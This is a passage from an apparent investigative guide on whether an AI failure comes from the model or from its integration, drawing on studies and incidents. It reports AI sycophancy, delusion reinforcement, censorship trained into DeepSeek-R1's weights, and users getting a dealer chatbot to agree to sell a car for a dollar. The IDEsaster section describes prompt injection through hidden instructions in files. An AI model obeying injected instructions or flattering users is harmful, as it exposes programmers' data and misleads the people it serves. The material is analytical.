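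Software engineers met the same problem in the 1980s. In N-version programming, several teams separately write a program for the same task, and the computer runs all the versions and takes a majority vote. The method works best if the versions rarely fail on the same input. Knight and Leveson tested whether this condition holds in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. They told the students not to discuss the work, then ran every program on the same million random test cases.

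The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and even the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the 126 or so expected if their failures were independent. On two of the tests, eight programs failed.

Some of the students made the same mistakes. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact mathematics but not when a computer rounds its numbers. Others tested whether three points lie on a straight line by checking only for an angle of zero, although an angle of 180 degrees also means a straight line. The common faults that Knight and Leveson analysed all involved programs from both universities, so one university's teaching can't explain them. In their opinion, none came from a flaw in the specification, the document that describes what the program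 must do. They thought that some parts of the problem might be harder than others.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents, systems in which a language model writes and tests code. They made 69 attempts, using combinations of five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the entry test. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, while about 115 such tests would be expected if the programs failed independently.

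Most of the faulty programs went wrong on two of the specification's 15 conditions. Both depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, when they needed the smallest circle that contains them. If the points are nearly in line, the first circle can be much larger than the second. Two other conditions were ambiguous about how to measure an angle, and the rounding rule gave different results for the two interpretations.

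Ron and colleagues trace many of the joint failures to parts of the specification that are "particularly hard or ambiguous", but an investigator should separate the hard parts from the ambiguous ones. The circle conditions, for example, have a right answer, and the agents got the geometry wrong. When a question is ambiguous, an answer marked as a failure may be based on a reasonable reading of it.

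The 429 joint failures also aren't 429 separate pieces of evidence, because a single mistake may account for most of them. Within each of Python, Rust and Pascal, the programs failed together on 419 tests, and these must be largely the same tests across the three languages.

The experiment also shows why a comparison with rivals is needed. Among pairs of programs that had each failed at least once, 34 of the 52 pairs from the same agent system (65%) failed on exactly the same tests, but so did 87 of the 158 pairs from different systems (55%). Only the 10-percentage-point gap could be due to sharing a system, and a gap that small could easily be chance. OpenAI's Codex was the one system whose accepted programs never failed, so the common mistakes were avoidable.

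### How often rival models choose the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of this kind for language models. It uses two public collections of answers to multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, it measures how often the two chose the same wrong option on questions both got wrong.

| Collection | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer, average pair | If models chose wrong answers at random |
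|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| HELM leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Every pair in the first collection agreed more often than random choice would produce, and so did 97.5% of pairs in the second. But random choice is a weak baseline, because some wrong answers are much more plausible than others. Suppose a question has three wrong options, and any model that gets it wrong picks the most plausible one 70% of the time and each of the others 15% of the time. Two models that err independently will then agree 0.7² + 0.15² + 0.15² of the time, or about 54%, which is close to the 60% on the HELM leaderboard.

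Kim and colleagues also looked at what predicts agreement between models. On the Hugging Face data, models from the same company agreed about 7 percentage points more, and models with the same base architecture about 8 points more. On HELM, models from the same company agreed only 2 points more, while two models that were both one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more. So a reporter who compares the best models from different providers, the ones companies are most likely to pay for, should expect them to agree on errors often. One possible reason is that accurate models get the easy questions right, so their remaining errors are on questions with a very tempting wrong answer.

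For their third dataset, the researchers had 20 models rate how well CVs matched job descriptions. They defined a model's error as its rating minus a human's rating. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the errors correlated at about 0.65. This figure is harder to interpret because the same human rating is subtracted from both models' ratings. If the human misjudged a CV, both models appear to have made the same error.

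The CV ratings also let the researchers simulate employers that use different models to assess the same applicants, which the records from pymetrics couldn't show. Each of 20 simulated employers picked a model at random and interviewed its top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interviews. The figure would have been 75% if all the employers had used one model, and 0.3% if their decisions had been unrelated. Some of the applicants who got no interviews may have been unsuited to the job, since every employer was filling the same position.

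When rival models all give the same answer and it is marked wrong, the marking may be at fault. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, Bradley (2024) examined how 37 models answered a test of more than 12,000 questions. All 37 were marked wrong on 160 of them. On one of these questions, all 37 chose the same option, and on six others, 36 of the 37 did. In six of these seven cases, the test's official answer was wrong or more than one option was right. If every rival model says that a customer has 14 days to cancel an order for a made-to-measure sofa, the reporter should reread the law before calling that answer an error.

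Using a language model to mark the answers is also risky. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overestimates the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marks a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given the same one. The failure matrix would then omit the shared errors the reporter is looking for. A person should check the answers against the law, at least for a sample large enough to show how often the judge is wrong.

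### Which rivals make a good comparison

A rival model is most useful if it has no hidden reason to share the suspected model's weaknesses. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) used samples of models' ordinary writing to try to predict which models would fail together. They collected about 190,000 answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and compressed the texts to measure how much they differed between models.

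The idea is that two texts with many patterns in common take up less space when compressed together. If C is the compressed size, the distance between texts x and y is:

(C(xy) − the smaller of C(x) and C(y)) ÷ the larger of C(x) and C(y)

If one text compresses to 1,000 bytes, the other to 1,200, and the two together to 1,900, the distance is (1,900 − 1,000) ÷ 1,200, or 0.75. Two texts can look alike just because they use the same characters about equally often. To remove this effect, Tieman and Markou repeated the measurement on scrambled copies of the answers and kept only the part of the distance that the scrambled copies didn't predict.

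They then gave the same 38 models questions from ten benchmarks, asking each question five times. For each pair of models, they took all the comparisons in which at least one model was wrong and measured how often both gave the same wrong answer. Their estimate of how often this would happen by chance is:

pᵢpⱼ ÷ (pᵢ + pⱼ − pᵢpⱼ) × h

Here pᵢ and pⱼ are the two models' error rates, and h is how often the other 36 models, when wrong on the same question, give the same wrong answer. Suppose one model is wrong 20% of the time, the other 30%, and h is one half. The expected rate is 0.06 ÷ 0.44 × 0.5, or about 7%. If the pair actually gives the same wrong answer in 20% of the comparisons, the excess is 13 percentage points. Dividing that by the largest possible excess, 93 points, gives a score of about 0.14.

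This baseline is much better than random choice because it accounts for tempting wrong answers. But it uses each model's overall error rate, so it doesn't account for some questions being harder than others. As in the calculation with hard and easy questions, differences in difficulty could explain some of the remaining excess.

Pairs of models whose writing differed more failed together less. The average score fell from 0.167 among the most similar pairs to 0.086 among the most different. After adjusting for the models' accuracy and for how similar their answers were in meaning, the rank correlation was −0.216 (−1 would be a perfect inverse ordering). It was negative on all ten benchmarks, but clearly different from zero on only four of them individually. Similarity in meaning alone predicted almost nothing about which models failed together.

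An investigator can't use a correlation this weak to predict whether two particular models will share a particular error, but it may help in choosing three or four rivals from a longer list. Even the most different pairs scored above zero, so the reporter shouldn't treat any rival as fully independent.

### Errors that rivals share and errors that only one makes

Published tests have found both kinds of error in competing chatbots, but many report them too broadly to show whether the chatbots fail in the same way. For an audit in *BMJ Open*, researchers asked five chatbots health questions in February 2025 and rated about half of the answers problematic. The models behind those chatbots are now old, and an overall rate doesn't show whether two chatbots failed on the same questions.

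In August, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) reported 39 major errors over five months of asking chatbots about fake pictures and false claims circulating online. Most of the models accepted a fake picture of a smashed window on a Ryanair plane as real. The incident did happen, on 10 July, but Full Fact's *Fake image of Ryanair plane after passenger was nearly sucked out* explains that the damage in the picture didn't match genuine photographs. The file also contained an invisible watermark from OpenAI's tools.

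The charity has since begun a regular benchmark, whose first report is Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. According to the Turkish news site in TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, the testers asked five chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks from mid-July. The chatbots were usually right. Among the errors from the two sets of tests were these:

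| False answer | Chatbots that gave it | A likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The fake Ryanair picture is real | Most of those tested | A hard task: the picture is false but the event is true |
| A fake picture of Earth from the Artemis II space mission is real | Two Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT | A weakness common to several providers' models |
| Asylum seekers get £8.86 a week, the rate until June 2025 | Gemini and Claude, in some answers | Old figures outnumber new ones in the models' sources |
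| 12,210 people reached the UK by small boat in the first half of 2026 | Gemini, on 4 August | A slip in one calculation |
| Keir Starmer is still prime minister | DeepSeek, on 15 September | Out-of-date information in one product |

The asylum figure closely resembles the 14-day answer, since in both cases a rule had changed and the answer still reflected the old version. If the reporter had tested only products built on Gemini, the error would have looked like a defect of Gemini. But Claude, which comes from a different company, gave the same outdated figure.

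The small-boats error is much more distinctive. Gemini took the total up to and including 1 August, 14,526, and subtracted July's 2,316 arrivals but not those on 1 August. If two products both gave the result, 12,210, they would very likely share a source. But a chatbot may make an error one day and not the next. Several chatbots gave different years on different days for England's last major football trophy. A reporter who tests the suspected model on Sunday and its rivals on Monday could mistake this variation for a difference between models.

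These are also tests of whole chatbots, which may search the web before answering, so DeepSeek's answer about the prime minister may not have come from the model's weights.

Invented software packages are a better example of errors that vary by model. A package is ready-made code that programmers install by name, and language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. In *We Have a Package for You!*, first released in 2024, Spracklen and colleagues had 16 models write hundreds of thousands of code samples. They then took prompts that had led to an invented name and ran each one ten more times. About 43% of the names appeared in all ten repeats, and 39% appeared in none. Around four in five of the invented names came from only one of the 16 models.

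Some of these names are both stable and peculiar to one model, which makes them the most useful to an investigator. Suppose two companies' coding assistants recommend the same nonexistent package. The auditor sends the request to the suspected model ten times and gets the name every time, then sends it to three rivals ten times each and never gets it. The request's difficulty is a poor explanation for the shared name, because a hard request would lead the rivals to invent names too, but probably different ones. The auditor still has to test the rivals because the other fifth of names were not unique to one model. The study's models are at least two years old, so its percentages may not hold for current ones.

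### Counting only the excess

These comparisons suggest that, on each question, the suspected model's failure rate is evidence of a defect in that model only to the extent that it exceeds the rivals' rate. The questions, the matching rule and the number of attempts have to be the same for every model.

In this invented example, the reporter asks the suspected model each question 100 times and asks three rivals 100 times each:

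| Question | Same false answer, suspected model | Same false answer, average of three rivals | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can I cancel an online order after three weeks? | 60% | 54% | 6 points |
| How long is the legal guarantee? | 70% | 5% | 65 points |

The excess on the first question could easily be chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from about −5 to 17 points. The error about the old cancellation period seems to reflect a general weakness of language models or a hard question. The error about the guarantee, however, is mostly specific to the suspected model.

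The reporter should use fresh answers from the suspected model, not the ones that first attracted attention. If the reporter picks questions because the model got them wrong and then counts those same wrong answers, the model will look worse than its rivals even if they are all equally good. Fresh answers don't remove this bias entirely, because each rival may have its own questions that it alone gets wrong. A higher error rate on the chosen questions can therefore show that the model is prone to these particular errors, but not that it's worse overall.

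A serious objection to the rule is that rival models aren't independent, because their makers train them on much of the same text and sometimes on one another's output. xAI said, for example, that Grok had been trained on ChatGPT's refusals. Kim and colleagues found two models, Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3 from the company Writer, that gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong. They knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. If an investigator had used one as the rival for the other, the excess would have been almost zero for nearly any error.

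The coding experiment has the same weakness. Ron and colleagues list shared training data as a confounder, and the missile problem has been public since the 1980s. The agents may have made the same mistake about circles because the geometry is hard, or because their models all learned from the same faulty code.

Rival models can therefore agree and all be defective, because a defect that all four have cancels out of the comparison, as it does in a model swap. If the excess is zero, the companies wouldn't have avoided the error by choosing one of the other three models. That matters to a company choosing a model, but a regulator may reasonably want all four providers to fix the defect.

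Asking people the same question can help show whether it is hard or the models share a weakness. If 20 shop employees read the current law and all answer 30 days, the question isn't especially hard or ambiguous, and the rivals' agreement more likely comes from their training. The error itself is also evidence, since difficulty alone wouldn't lead several models to the nonexistent Form C-12. If rival models did name that form when asked the bare question, the most likely explanation would be shared training text or copied output, and the reporter should look for the web page where the form first appeared.

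## Comparing products that share a model but behave differently

Besides asking rival models the same question, the reporter can compare different products built on the same model. The reporter already has one useful pair, since the furniture retailer's assistant gives 14 days as its answer and the fourth company's gives 30.

If both assistants really run the same model and received the same question but answered differently, then by Mill's method of difference something besides the model must affect the answer. It could be the system prompt, a help page, a guardrail or the way the provider serves the model to each customer.

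Providers usually offer a model both through an API and in their own chatbot, which creates another pair like this. The chatbot has its own integration, so a reporter who types the question into it is testing one more product. The result may not hold for the three companies, whose software calls the API.

### The same questions through an API and a chatbot

In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) put the same questions to each of seven chatbots on its website and to the closest matching model in the API. They tested two versions of ChatGPT, three of Claude and two of Gemini. The questions came from nine benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). Six cover general knowledge and reasoning, and the others cover social bias, factual reliability and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

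The researchers turned off memory and chat history and used a fresh browser profile for each trial. They also switched off tools such as web search, except in Gemini, where they could only ask the model not to search. Because providers can update a model at any time, the software waited until every session had a question ready and then submitted them all within seconds. They ran each question five times on each side between March and May 2026.

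All seven systems scored higher through the API than in the chatbots, by an average of 3.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 5.6). Results were also slightly more consistent through the API, where two runs of the same question were either both right or both wrong 96.9% of the time, compared with 94.8% in the chatbots.

Some individual differences were much larger. The sycophancy benchmark uses posts by people who ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute, and pairs each with a version that reverses who was in the wrong. A model that sides with the writer in both versions is agreeing with whoever asks. Claude Haiku 4.5 did this for about 27% of the pairs through the API and 56% in the chatbot. On a test of choosing which of two words fits a blank, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 94% through the API and 75% in ChatGPT. But the chatbot did better in seven of the 63 combinations of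 system and benchmark.

Wang and colleagues then tried to make the API behave like the chatbots. For five of the systems, they added system prompts that people had circulated online as the chatbots' own. The API's answers became about as inconsistent as the chatbots', but the average size of the accuracy gap, ignoring its direction, barely changed, from 6.5 points to 6.4. Changing the settings for randomness made no significant difference to accuracy, and changing the amount of reasoning affected one model on one benchmark. These attempts make some explanations less likely without ruling any of them out:

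| Possible source of the gap | What the researchers did | What could still be true |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Added the circulated prompts to API requests | The circulated texts are incomplete or out of date |
| Randomness and reasoning settings | Varied one setting at a time, for four models on two benchmarks | The chatbots use a combination that nobody tried |
| Routing | Used one network and one subscription tier per provider, and rotated accounts | The provider runs hidden experiments on some users |
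| Serving layer | Sent the questions at the same time | Chatbot and API run on different hardware or software |
| Weights | Matched model names using public documentation | Chatbot and API run different snapshots |

The possibility of different snapshots matters most. Wang and colleagues couldn't confirm that any chatbot and its API counterpart ran the same snapshot, which they call a central limitation. The gap between the chatbot and the API for GPT-5.4 Thinking was 4.6 points, and the average difference between GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 through the API was 4.5, so a website that served another version without saying so could produce a gap that large. The study is therefore strong evidence that an API score can misdescribe a chatbot, but weaker evidence that the same weights behave differently in two places.

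### Delusions, health questions and pseudo-science

Three other audits from 2026 compared APIs with chatbots on narrower subjects. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a user with conspiratorial, manic or pseudo-scientific ideas. They ran 14 scenarios of 20 turns each on GPT-4o and GPT-5, both through the API and in ChatGPT, for 56 conversations in all. Two research assistants graded every reply for harmful behaviour, such as reinforcing a delusion, and for helpful behaviour, such as referring the user to outside support.

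GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in ChatGPT, where it referred users to outside support 40 times as often. GPT-5 differed less between the two, and it behaved somewhat worse in ChatGPT. An investigator therefore can't correct an API result by assuming that the chatbot is always safer.

Kirgis and colleagues assumed that ChatGPT and the API models they tested had the same underlying models, because OpenAI's documentation describes those API models as a way to evaluate ChatGPT's behaviour. But one API model's behaviour completely reversed between tests two months apart. If the reporter tests the furniture retailer in March and the fourth company in May, an update to the model could explain the whole difference between their answers.

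Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges of Auditing*, asked 50 questions from patients, three times each, in ChatGPT and through the API. With GPT-5.3, ChatGPT's answers averaged 377 words, against 268 through the API, and 37% contained an emoji, against under 1% through the API. ChatGPT asked the patient for more information in 76% of its GPT-5.3 answers and the API in 54%, but with GPT-5.4 the figures were 52% for ChatGPT and 77% for the API.

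The medical content differed much less. Pu and colleagues measured the proportion of clinical concepts in a pair of answers that appeared in both. For GPT-5.3, this overlap was 0.615 between a ChatGPT answer and an API answer, only slightly lower than the 0.653 between two answers from the same source.

Any comparison of products needs a baseline for how much answers vary within a single product. When ChatGPT or the API answered the same question twice using GPT-5.4 with web search, the two answers had only 17 to 18% of their cited pages in common. Answers from ChatGPT and the API had about 11% in common, so most of the variation would have occurred without any change of product.

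The largest difference comes from Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026), in *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*. They asked models to rate the scientific credibility of three statements from 0 to 100. One stated basic evolutionary biology, one stated a long-refuted theory of inheritance, and one used real biology to reach unsupported conclusions about ethnic groups and migration. Every model rated the first statement near 100 and the second near 0, on the web and through the API. The third statement gave very different results:

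| Model | Date | Average score, API | Average score, web |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | November 2025 | 74.8 | 71.7 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | February 2026 | 75.0 | 5.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | February 2026 | 15.0 | 35.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | November 2025 | 34.7 | 12.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | November 2025 | 25.0 | Refused in all 15 runs |

The 5.5 is an average of 15 web answers. 13 of them were 0, and the other two were 40 and 42. In one run, Grok answered 40 and then added a 0. Scarso and colleagues interpret the zeros as a breakdown, partly because the versions of Grok that reason before answering gave moderate scores on the web. But Grok rated the basic biology correctly on the web, so it wasn't answering 0 to everything. An instruction or filter aimed at this subject would also fit the results.

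Testing only the API in February would have suggested that Grok 4.1 Fast was credulous about this claim, while testing only the website would have suggested the opposite. Both were called Grok 4.1 Fast, but testers would not have known whether the two products ran the same weights.

An earlier change in Grok shows how hard it is to identify the layer responsible. In late October 2025, Grok 4 on the web gave the third statement scores from 10 to 92. By 8–11 November, the scores had settled between 70 and 75, while the API average stayed at 24.8. In between, Elon Musk reposted a claim, attributed to sources inside xAI, that the company had updated Grok's system prompts. Scarso and colleagues call this a silent patch to the configuration.

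A change of model would explain the shift in scores at least as well. Later that month, a different model, Grok 4 Fast, gave exactly 70 in all 20 of its API runs. If xAI had started sending web users to Grok 4 Fast without changing the label, the scores would have shifted in this way.

### DeepSeek-R1 in the app and elsewhere

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, published the weights of its model R1 in January 2025. Anyone with enough computing power can run R1 outside DeepSeek's service, which makes it much easier to tell a refusal that comes from the weights from one that the service adds.

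That month, Wired compared R1 in DeepSeek's own app, on the servers of the hosting company Together AI, and on one of the magazine's computers. When asked in the app how the authorities treat Chinese journalists who report on sensitive topics, R1 began a long answer, but a message suggesting a change of subject then replaced it. The copies outside the app didn't delete answers like this, though the model could still favour the Chinese government's view.

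In *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) learned how such deletions work by decrypting the traffic between their browser and five Chinese chatbots. In March 2025 they asked 80 questions in English and two forms of written Chinese, sending each of the 240 versions five times. DeepSeek's chatbot, which was running another of the company's models, DeepSeek-V3, blocked 88 of the versions at least once.

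Some blocks came before the model had produced anything. In about 62% of DeepSeek's blocks, the model had begun to answer when the server sent an error marked as a content filter, and the service removed the answer. This often happened with the question "Who is the leader of China?", apparently because the answer named Xi Jinping. On screen, a block by DeepSeek's filter looked much like a refusal by the model, so a screenshot wouldn't have shown which was responsible.

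In the same study, four of the chatbots failed in the same way even though they came from four companies that each use their own model. All four blocked the question "What happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989?" in Chinese before any answer began. The likely common cause is Chinese law, which requires providers to suppress such content.

Some censorship is also built into R1's weights. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) studied the published model without DeepSeek's app. They counted an answer as censored if R1 skipped its usual written reasoning and either refused or gave a stock reply praising China. They gathered about 10,030 English questions that R1 censored but three American models didn't treat as unsafe. R1 gave the stock reply to 97% of these questions, so a search for refusals alone would have missed nearly all of them.

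Those questions can't show how often R1 censors, because the researchers kept only the ones it had censored. For a fairer measure, they wrote 30 new questions on each of 96 sensitive topics. R1 censored every question on 66 of the topics and more than 90% of the questions on 86.

*DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored* describes how the search company Perplexity changed R1's weights by training it further on factual answers to politically sensitive questions. In Perplexity's own test of 1,000 prompts, the original model censored about 85% of sensitive questions and the retrained version censored none. Perplexity had an interest in a good result, but its test and the findings of Naseh and colleagues are together strong evidence that the weights produce much of R1's censorship.

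However, a local copy called "R1" may be a different model. The full R1 has 671 billion weights, far too many for an ordinary computer. DeepSeek also trained six smaller models on R1's output and released them with "R1" in their names. Naseh and colleagues gave them the same 10,030 questions, and none censored more than 0.3%. If Wired's computer ran one of these, the magazine had changed the weights as well as the host. A reporter who tested only a smaller model could wrongly conclude that all the censorship came from DeepSeek's app.

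A model can pick up this behaviour from very little training. Naseh and colleagues trained a small Alibaba model on 1,000 ordinary examples plus 30 censored answers about Taiwan. It then censored its answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan, while its mathematics and science scores hardly fell. Two companies could therefore start from the same published weights and get different behaviour because one of them, or its vendor, had trained its copy further, and tests of general ability might not reveal the difference.

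A model can refuse more questions on a hosted service even when its weights are nearly free of censorship. A downloaded copy of Alibaba's QwQ-32B clearly refused only 13 of the 10,030 questions. Naseh and colleagues found that the same model was much stricter on Alibaba's website, though they give no figure. Most of the refusals that web users saw therefore probably came from the service.

### xAI's explanation of Grok's offensive posts

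When a provider keeps its weights private, outsiders have much less evidence about what caused a failure. On 8 July 2025, Grok's account on X posted antisemitic messages, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Four days later xAI apologised and blamed an update to code that ran before the model, which it said was "independent of the underlying language model". According to xAI, the update had been active for 16 hours and had made Grok echo the posts it was replying to, including extremist ones. The company also named instructions it held responsible, such as one not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct.

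Outsiders could check part of this because the posts were public and dated, and xAI had been publishing Grok's system prompts since May. The public record showed that xAI had recently told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, and that it deleted this instruction on the day of the posts. Outsiders could not inspect the rest of the code or run the same model with and without the update. xAI also launched a new model, Grok 4, on 9 July, so any difference between Grok's replies before and after that week could come from the changed instructions, the new model, or both.

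Even if every detail of the statement is true, it only shows where xAI made the change that set off the posts, not what another model would have written given the same instructions and the same extremist posts as input. If rival models would have declined to praise Hitler under those conditions, both the update and the model were necessary for what happened. Sending the same instructions and posts to several models would test this, but only xAI had all the material.

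### What different behaviour says about the cause

A provider accused of causing the 14-day answer could use the fourth company's assistant in its defence. The argument would go like this:

1. The furniture retailer's assistant and the fourth company's assistant run the same model.
2. Both received the same question.
3. The retailer's assistant says 14 days, and the fourth company's says 30.
4. If the model were sufficient for the 14-day answer, both would say 14.
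5. So the model isn't sufficient.
6. So the model didn't cause the 14-day answer.

The claim that both assistants were running the same model during each test needs evidence from logs.

The difference between the answers also has to persist when the question is repeated. Suppose the model answers "14 days" 60% of the time in both products because neither integration affects the answer. A reporter who asks each assistant once will get different answers 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). If the reporter asks each assistant 20 times and the fourth company's assistant never answers "14 days", chance is very unlikely to explain the difference.

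Those facts show that the model isn't sufficient to cause the failure. The final step still doesn't follow, because the model could be necessary or contribute. The fourth company may have written the new 30-day rule into its system prompt, and the model may be repeating it. Without that line, the same model might say 14 days. Philosophers call this masking. A glass packed in foam, for example, is still fragile even though it survives a fall. Guardrails can also mask a model's tendency to fail.

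*Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, by Scarso and colleagues, similarly goes too far in concluding that a commercial model's stance on such claims comes from its deployment configuration and not from the model. The paper's own API results suggest that the model matters too. In November 2025, Grok 4 Fast gave the pseudo-scientific statement 70, while Grok 3 gave it 30 and Grok 4 gave it 24, all through xAI's API. Because the interface was the same, differences between the models are a natural explanation. The web results do show that the API score isn't enough to tell what a user of the website will see.

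Some products never show a failure because they never receive the question that triggers it. Naseh and colleagues had R1 summarise and translate 1,965 articles that had disappeared from the Chinese internet, along with 55 Wikipedia pages on sensitive subjects. They found no censorship in either task. A news company that used R1 only for translation could truthfully report that its product had never censored anything, even though the same model censored its answers to direct questions about those subjects almost every time.

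The argument about the two assistants requires that both received the same question, and such a product doesn't meet that requirement. It therefore can't show whether the model is sufficient for the failure when someone does ask, let alone whether the model contributes. It shows only that the model doesn't fail on every kind of task.

Counting products that never receive the relevant question as successes can make a serious failure look rare. Suppose 50 products run the suspected model, but only ten receive questions about cancelling an order, and six of those ten wrongly answer 14 days. The provider could truthfully announce that 44 of the 50 products, or 88%, had never given the wrong answer, even though 60% of the products that received the question gave it.

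Masking can also weaken the evidence from the fourth company's correct answer. The reporter earlier counted that answer as favouring the shared help page over a model defect by 7 to 1, assuming that a defect would probably have caused a wrong answer there too. But if the fourth company's system prompt states the 30-day rule, the right answer might be 90% probable under either explanation. The ratio is then 1, and the reporter is back at even odds. The fourth company could test for masking by removing that line from the prompt and asking its assistant the question again.

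## Looking for shared integration that could explain the failure

If the fourth company's assistant still says 30 days without that line in its prompt, the reporter has to find out what the other three assistants have in common besides the model. Even companies with no visible connection can share a lot without knowing it. The table lists seven things to look for, with an invented example of how each could lead to the 14-day answer.

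| What the companies may share | How it could make all three assistants say 14 days | Records that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot vendor | The vendor gives every client the same outdated prompt or help page | Contracts, invoices, subprocessor lists, the code that loads the chat window on each website |
| Software framework | A default setting leaves the new rule out of the text that reaches the model | Lists of software components and versions, configuration files |
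| Example prompt | Each company's developers copied a sample prompt that mentions 14 days | The system prompts, and old versions of the documentation |
| Retrieval design | All three products search the same old government leaflet | Logs of the passages retrieved for each question |
| Tool permissions | The assistants can look up an order but not the current terms of sale | Permission settings, logs of tool use |
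| Serving layer | A fault on the provider's servers changes some answers | Status pages, the provider's own incident reports, request logs with times and hosts |
| Testing contractor | The contractor's answer key predates the new law, so "14 days" passes the test | Test reports, the answer key, the contractor's client list |

A shared component didn't necessarily cause the failure. A popular framework (ready-made code for building such products), like a popular model, will often be in all three assistants by chance. The reporter also has to check that each product was using the component when it failed, and that the component could have produced that particular answer.

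A default setting can cause a false answer even if it contains no false information. Suppose the framework sends the model the three passages that best match the customer's question. Each shop's website has several old product pages with the old 14-day rule and one new page with the 30-day rule. The new page ranks fourth in the search results, so the model never receives it. If the developers raise the limit to five passages, the model receives both rules and may answer correctly. The retrieval log would show which passages the model had received when it answered.

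Copied example prompts can be easy to recognise because developers sometimes forget to change the details. If the phone company's prompt and the gym's both introduce the assistant as an employee of "Sunny Acres Garden Centre", they probably came from the same tutorial. The reporter should check older versions of the tutorial, because its writers may have corrected the cancellation period after the companies copied it.

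### One vendor and hundreds of car dealers

In December 2023, a chatbot on the website of Chevrolet of Watsonville, a car dealer in California, agreed to sell a new Chevrolet Tahoe for one dollar. Users also got it to write code and recommend rival cars. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's ChatGPT, but the dealer had bought it from a vendor called Fullpath, which, Futurism reported, supplied hundreds of dealerships. If other Fullpath dealers' chatbots failed in the same way, the cause could be Fullpath's integration rather than OpenAI's model, so those dealers count roughly as one integration when looking for the cause.

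The vendor was also in a good position to see how widespread the problem was. Fullpath's chief executive told Gizmodo that his team could review the logs of every request sent to the chatbot. In his own account, *What Really Happened When Fullpath’s ChatGPT Chatbot Went Viral* (Horwitz, 2023), the executive counts 3,000 attempts to make the chatbot say silly things and says 99% of them failed, which would leave about 30 successes. Nobody outside the company seems to have checked these figures, and he was defending his product.

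By the time The Autopian tried to reproduce the failure, about a day after the first posts on social media, the chatbots refused questions unrelated to cars, so it couldn't prove that the screenshots were genuine. Motor1's *We Tried To Buy A $1 Ford Bronco From AI Chatbots* describes a similar attempt on Ford dealers' chatbots, which also failed. That result is weak evidence that the Ford chatbots were safer. If 1% of attempts succeed, as Horwitz's figures imply, a reporter who tries 20 times has an 82% chance of never succeeding.

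The quick fix suggests that Fullpath could have prevented the failures by restricting the chatbot to car sales. General-purpose models are meant to write computer code on request, so the chatbot wrote code because that restriction was missing. It is harder to tell whether the model was also at fault for the one-dollar offer. Horwitz says users got the chatbot to repeat the price after them, and a better model might have refused to repeat a promise that no car dealer would make. To find out, an investigator would have to send the same messages to other models with Fullpath's original prompt.

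### The editors underneath AI coding tools

Many companies now sell code editors, known as IDEs (integrated development environments), with an AI assistant built in. The Hacker News (2025) reported in December that the security researcher Ari Marzouk had found about 30 flaws in such tools over six months. The flaws, which he named IDEsaster, could let an attacker steal data or run code on a programmer's computer. They affected products including Cursor, Windsurf, Kiro, GitHub Copilot, Zed and Junie. Twenty-four of the flaws had received numbers in CVE, the public catalogue of security flaws.

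Marzouk was most surprised that several of his attacks worked against every AI editor he tested. He thinks the companies left the underlying editor out of their threat models, their analyses of what an attacker might do, and treated its features as safe because they had been there for years. But a feature that is safe when only the programmer can use it may become dangerous when an AI assistant can use it too, because the assistant may follow instructions that a stranger has hidden in a file.

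The tools aren't all built on the same editor. Cursor and Windsurf are modified versions of Microsoft's VS Code, while Zed's developers wrote their own and Junie runs inside editors made by JetBrains. A single piece of faulty code therefore can't explain all of Marzouk's results. The companies seem to have shared an assumption, which is harder to find in records than a shared component. An investigator could ask each company for its threat model and check whether it includes the old features.

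The models may also have contributed. An attack that relies on hidden instructions works only if the model follows them, and language models from many providers are known to have this weakness. The attack would then need both the old feature and a model that follows the instructions, so either restricting the feature or using a more resistant model could stop it.

Security bulletins sometimes show more precisely what products share. Amazon Web Services' *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) describes two coding assistants that could run certain commands without asking the user to confirm. Those commands could expose the assistant to a malicious file. The shared factor is a tool permission, and a confirmation step would have let the user stop the command whichever model had requested it.

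AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) traces one flaw to a component that Amazon's coding assistant uses in its plugins for four editors. In versions before 1.65.0, commands in a malicious project's configuration files could run when a user opened the project and chose to trust it. As AWS describes it, the flaw doesn't require the language model to produce anything, so replacing the model would make no difference. The component's name and version number show that failures in the four plugins are a single case. Without those details, someone who saw all four fail might count four cases and suspect the model they share.

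### Faults on the provider's servers

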